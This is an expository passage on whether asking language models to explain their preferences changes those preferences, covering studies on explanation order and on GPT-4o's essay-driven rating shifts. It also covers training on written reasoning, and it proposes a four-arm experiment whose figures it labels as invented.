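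All three studies are about reasoning, which isn't quite the same as explaining one's own behaviour. A model told to "think step by step" has to work on the problem, whereas one told to "explain which option you prefer and why" has to justify a choice. Having to justify a choice can lead people to pick whatever is easiest to defend, such as a poster of a cat on a rope. The difference hardly mattered on Liu and colleagues' logic task, but it may matter more for preferences, which have no right answer.

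### Announcing the request

When a model answers first, its explanation comes too late to affect the answer. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) makes this point about greedy inference, in which a model always adds the most probable next token. The same is true when the model picks tokens partly at random, because it never goes back to change earlier ones. An exception is a system that drafts several complete responses and keeps the best, since a persuasive explanation could help an answer get chosen.

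A request for an explanation could affect a model's choice if the model receives it before choosing, as when a user writes "choose one, then explain your choice". The students in the 1993 insight experiments knew that they would have to report their strategies, and they may have reacted to a similar announcement.

*Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) allows a rough comparison. A model judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and its explanation was a score for each word's contribution.

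| What the model had to do | Correct |
|---|---|
| Only classify the review | 92% |
| Classify, then explain | 88% |
| Explain, then classify | 85% |

The 4-point drop between the first two rows could come from the request for an explanation, but not from the explanation's text, which the model hadn't written yet. The text can account for at most the other 3 points. The researchers think word scores suit this task badly, so a model that has to base its answer on them does worse. In the phrase "not bad", for example, "bad" would probably get a negative score although the phrase is mildly positive.

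These differences are small, and the prompts differed in more than the request to explain. A researcher would need about 900 reviews per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true drop from 92 to 88 percent, and about 2,000 for a drop from 88 to 85. The model is also several years old. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures, but the design is useful because it separates the request from the explanation.

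*Lost in Interpretation* (2026) reports a related comparison. Models had to pick out the passages of a text that supported their answer and write an explanation in a specified language. They chose largely the same passages whether they picked them before or after explaining. The average overlap was 0.87, meaning that out of 100 different passages chosen across the two orders, 87 would be chosen in both.

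The researchers conclude that the instruction about language affects everything a model writes, including what comes before the explanation. That is possible, but the overlap alone doesn't establish it, because the two orders would also give overlapping results if neither the instruction nor the explanation affected the passages. The overlap does show that writing the explanation first made little difference on this task. Measuring the effect of announcing the explanation would require a third condition that never mentions one.

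### Effects on later answers

The best-known experiment on how a model's own text affects its later answers used essays instead of explanations. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin, or an essay about the normal distribution as a control. They then told it an unrelated task would follow and asked it to rate Putin's leadership, economic effectiveness, vision and impact on Russia.

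The ratings moved strongly towards whichever essay GPT-4o had written, although the prompt included "Please do not base your answers on the prior task". In a second study with 900 runs, Lehr and colleagues also varied how they asked for the essay. In half of the prompts, they ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In the others, they said that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations.

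| Essay | Ordered | "Free choice" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Giving GPT-4o a supposedly free choice increased the effect of each kind of essay, relative to the control essay, by a little under 0.3 standard deviations. People also tend to change their attitudes more after arguing for a position they think they chose. Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human self, at least in this respect. They had Claude 3.5 rate the essays to check whether GPT-4o wrote better ones when given a choice, and differences in quality didn't explain the result.

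The effects are far larger than those usually found in people, but the comparison is misleading because researchers measure effect sizes relative to how much ratings vary within a group. People's ratings of a politician vary widely because some are admirers and others are critics, while 150 runs of one model with the same prompt give fairly similar ratings. A modest change on a seven-point scale can therefore count as a very large effect for the model.

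Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reject the idea of a self. They point out that everything a model does in a conversation depends on the text it has been given, including any text about free choice, and that irrelevant details of a prompt can have large and strange effects. In the abstract of their preprint of the same title, they add that essays shifted GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written them. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues answer that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance. They also say that new data invalidate their critics' evidence.

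Both sides accept that the essay influences later answers, but they disagree about whether it matters that GPT-4o wrote the essay itself and supposedly chose to. A person can remember having argued for a policy without seeing her essay again, but a model has no memory of writing apart from the text. Authorship can therefore matter only if something in the text conveys it, such as a label or the model's habitual style.

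A self-explanation would probably have a smaller effect than these essays, which were one-sided on request. An explanation usually supports what the model has just done, so a model that takes the £500 and writes that it prefers to avoid risk may be more likely to avoid risk in the next question too. This would resemble text lock-in in vision-language models. The Putin experiment suggests that telling the model to ignore its earlier text may not be enough, so it's safer to ask the next question in a new conversation.

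### Training on explanations

Training changes a model's weights, so its effects can appear in conversations that contain no explanation. Because developers often train models on written reasoning, Kou and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They compared how often versions of the same models from different stages of training gave the everyday reading of "some", always with thinking turned off.

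| Model and training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, trained on written reasoning | 76% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 41% | 86% |
| OLMo-3, rewarded for correct mathematics without training on written reasoning | 76% | 78% |
| Tülu-3, trained on preferences between answers | 46% | 14% |

Both models that learned from written reasoning changed a great deal, but in opposite directions. Tülu-3 changed about as much without that kind of training. So training on reasoning can accompany large changes in how a model answers directly, but these results don't let a developer predict the direction. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are correlational. The training data also differed in ways other than whether they included reasoning.

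OLMo-3 may have learned during training to give literal readings of "some" directly, where it had previously needed to think in writing first. After preference training, thinking still lowered its rate of everyday readings by 32 points. By the end of training, its direct answers had become more literal, and thinking lowered the rate by less than 3 points.

Not every behaviour changes this way. Pradhan and Goley followed an OLMo 3 model through four stages of training, including two rounds that rewarded it for answers that could be checked. The model got better at discounting analysts whose methods made no sense, but the difference in influence between valid and impossible statistics rose only from 0.02 at the first stage to 0.06 at the last. Pradhan and Goley suggest that the model learned to reason from the numbers it was given but seldom had to check them.

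None of these models learned from explanations of its own choices. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes systems that come closer, because they learn to give answers and explanations together. It notes that this can make the two more consistent, but greater consistency doesn't show whether the answers or the explanations changed. A model that takes the gamble but describes itself as cautious could become consistent either by turning down the gamble or by describing itself as risk-seeking.

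A direct test would train one copy of a model on its explanations for cautious choices and another on its explanations for risky ones, with the choices removed from both sets. A third copy would train on the same amount of unrelated text. All three would then make new choices without explaining them. The choices have to be removed because a model trained on "I'll take the £500, since I dislike risk" is also being trained to take the £500.

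### A test with four arms

Measuring the effect of an explanation within a conversation takes far fewer resources. Suppose a researcher writes thousands of different choices between a guaranteed sum and a gamble. She randomly assigns 1,000 choices to each arm of the experiment and presents each choice in a new conversation. The results here are invented.

| What comes before the choice | Gamble chosen |
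|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% |
| Neutral text of the same length | 60% |
| The model's explanation of which option it prefers and why | 48% |

Explaining lowers the share of gambles by 14 points compared with choosing directly. Neutral text alone accounts for 2 of these, a difference that could easily be chance. The remaining 12 points, from 60 to 48, are the effect of the content. The 95 percent margin of error is

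1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 1000 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 1000) ≈ 0.043,

or about 4 points either way, so the true effect is probably between 8 and 16 points.

The request to explain could itself cause some of the 12-point difference, because the model in the neutral-text arm was never asked to explain anything. The researcher can control for this by telling the model in that arm that it will have to explain its choice afterwards. Both arms would then contain the same request and differ only in what the model writes before choosing.

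She should also check how many explanations begin with a decision. If the model writes "I prefer the £500 because it's certain", it has chosen before giving any reasons. The request has still changed the model's behaviour, but the reasons can't have. Asking for the advantages and disadvantages of both options before any preference would test whether the reasons matter.

In the fourth arm, another model writes an explanation for each choice. The researcher inserts it where the first model's own explanation would go, then lets the first model choose. This separates the effect of having an explanation in the conversation from the effect of what the first model tends to write.

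| Gamble chosen after another model's explanation | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| About 48% | An explanation has this effect whichever of the two models writes it |
| About 60% | The effect depends on something specific to the first model's explanations |
| About 54% | Some of the effect is specific to the first model's explanations |

If the result is about 60 percent, the other model may have a stronger preference for gambling and so have argued for it more often. The researcher should therefore compare explanations that favour the same option. If a difference remains, it could come from the quality of the arguments or from their style.

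This arm doesn't test whether the text's authorship affects the model's behaviour. Pasting the model's own explanation back in the same place wouldn't either, because fixed weights give the same probabilities for the same text. To test it, the researcher could use identical explanations and vary only the label, describing half as the model's own and half as another model's. That would also be a fair way to settle part of the dispute about the Putin essays.

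The margin of 4 points depends on having 1,000 different choices in each arm. If the researcher wrote only 50 and ran each 20 times, she would still have 1,000 answers. But a model often answers the same question the same way, so in the worst case she would learn no more than from 50 answers. The margin would then be about 19 points, and a difference of 12 points could be due to chance.
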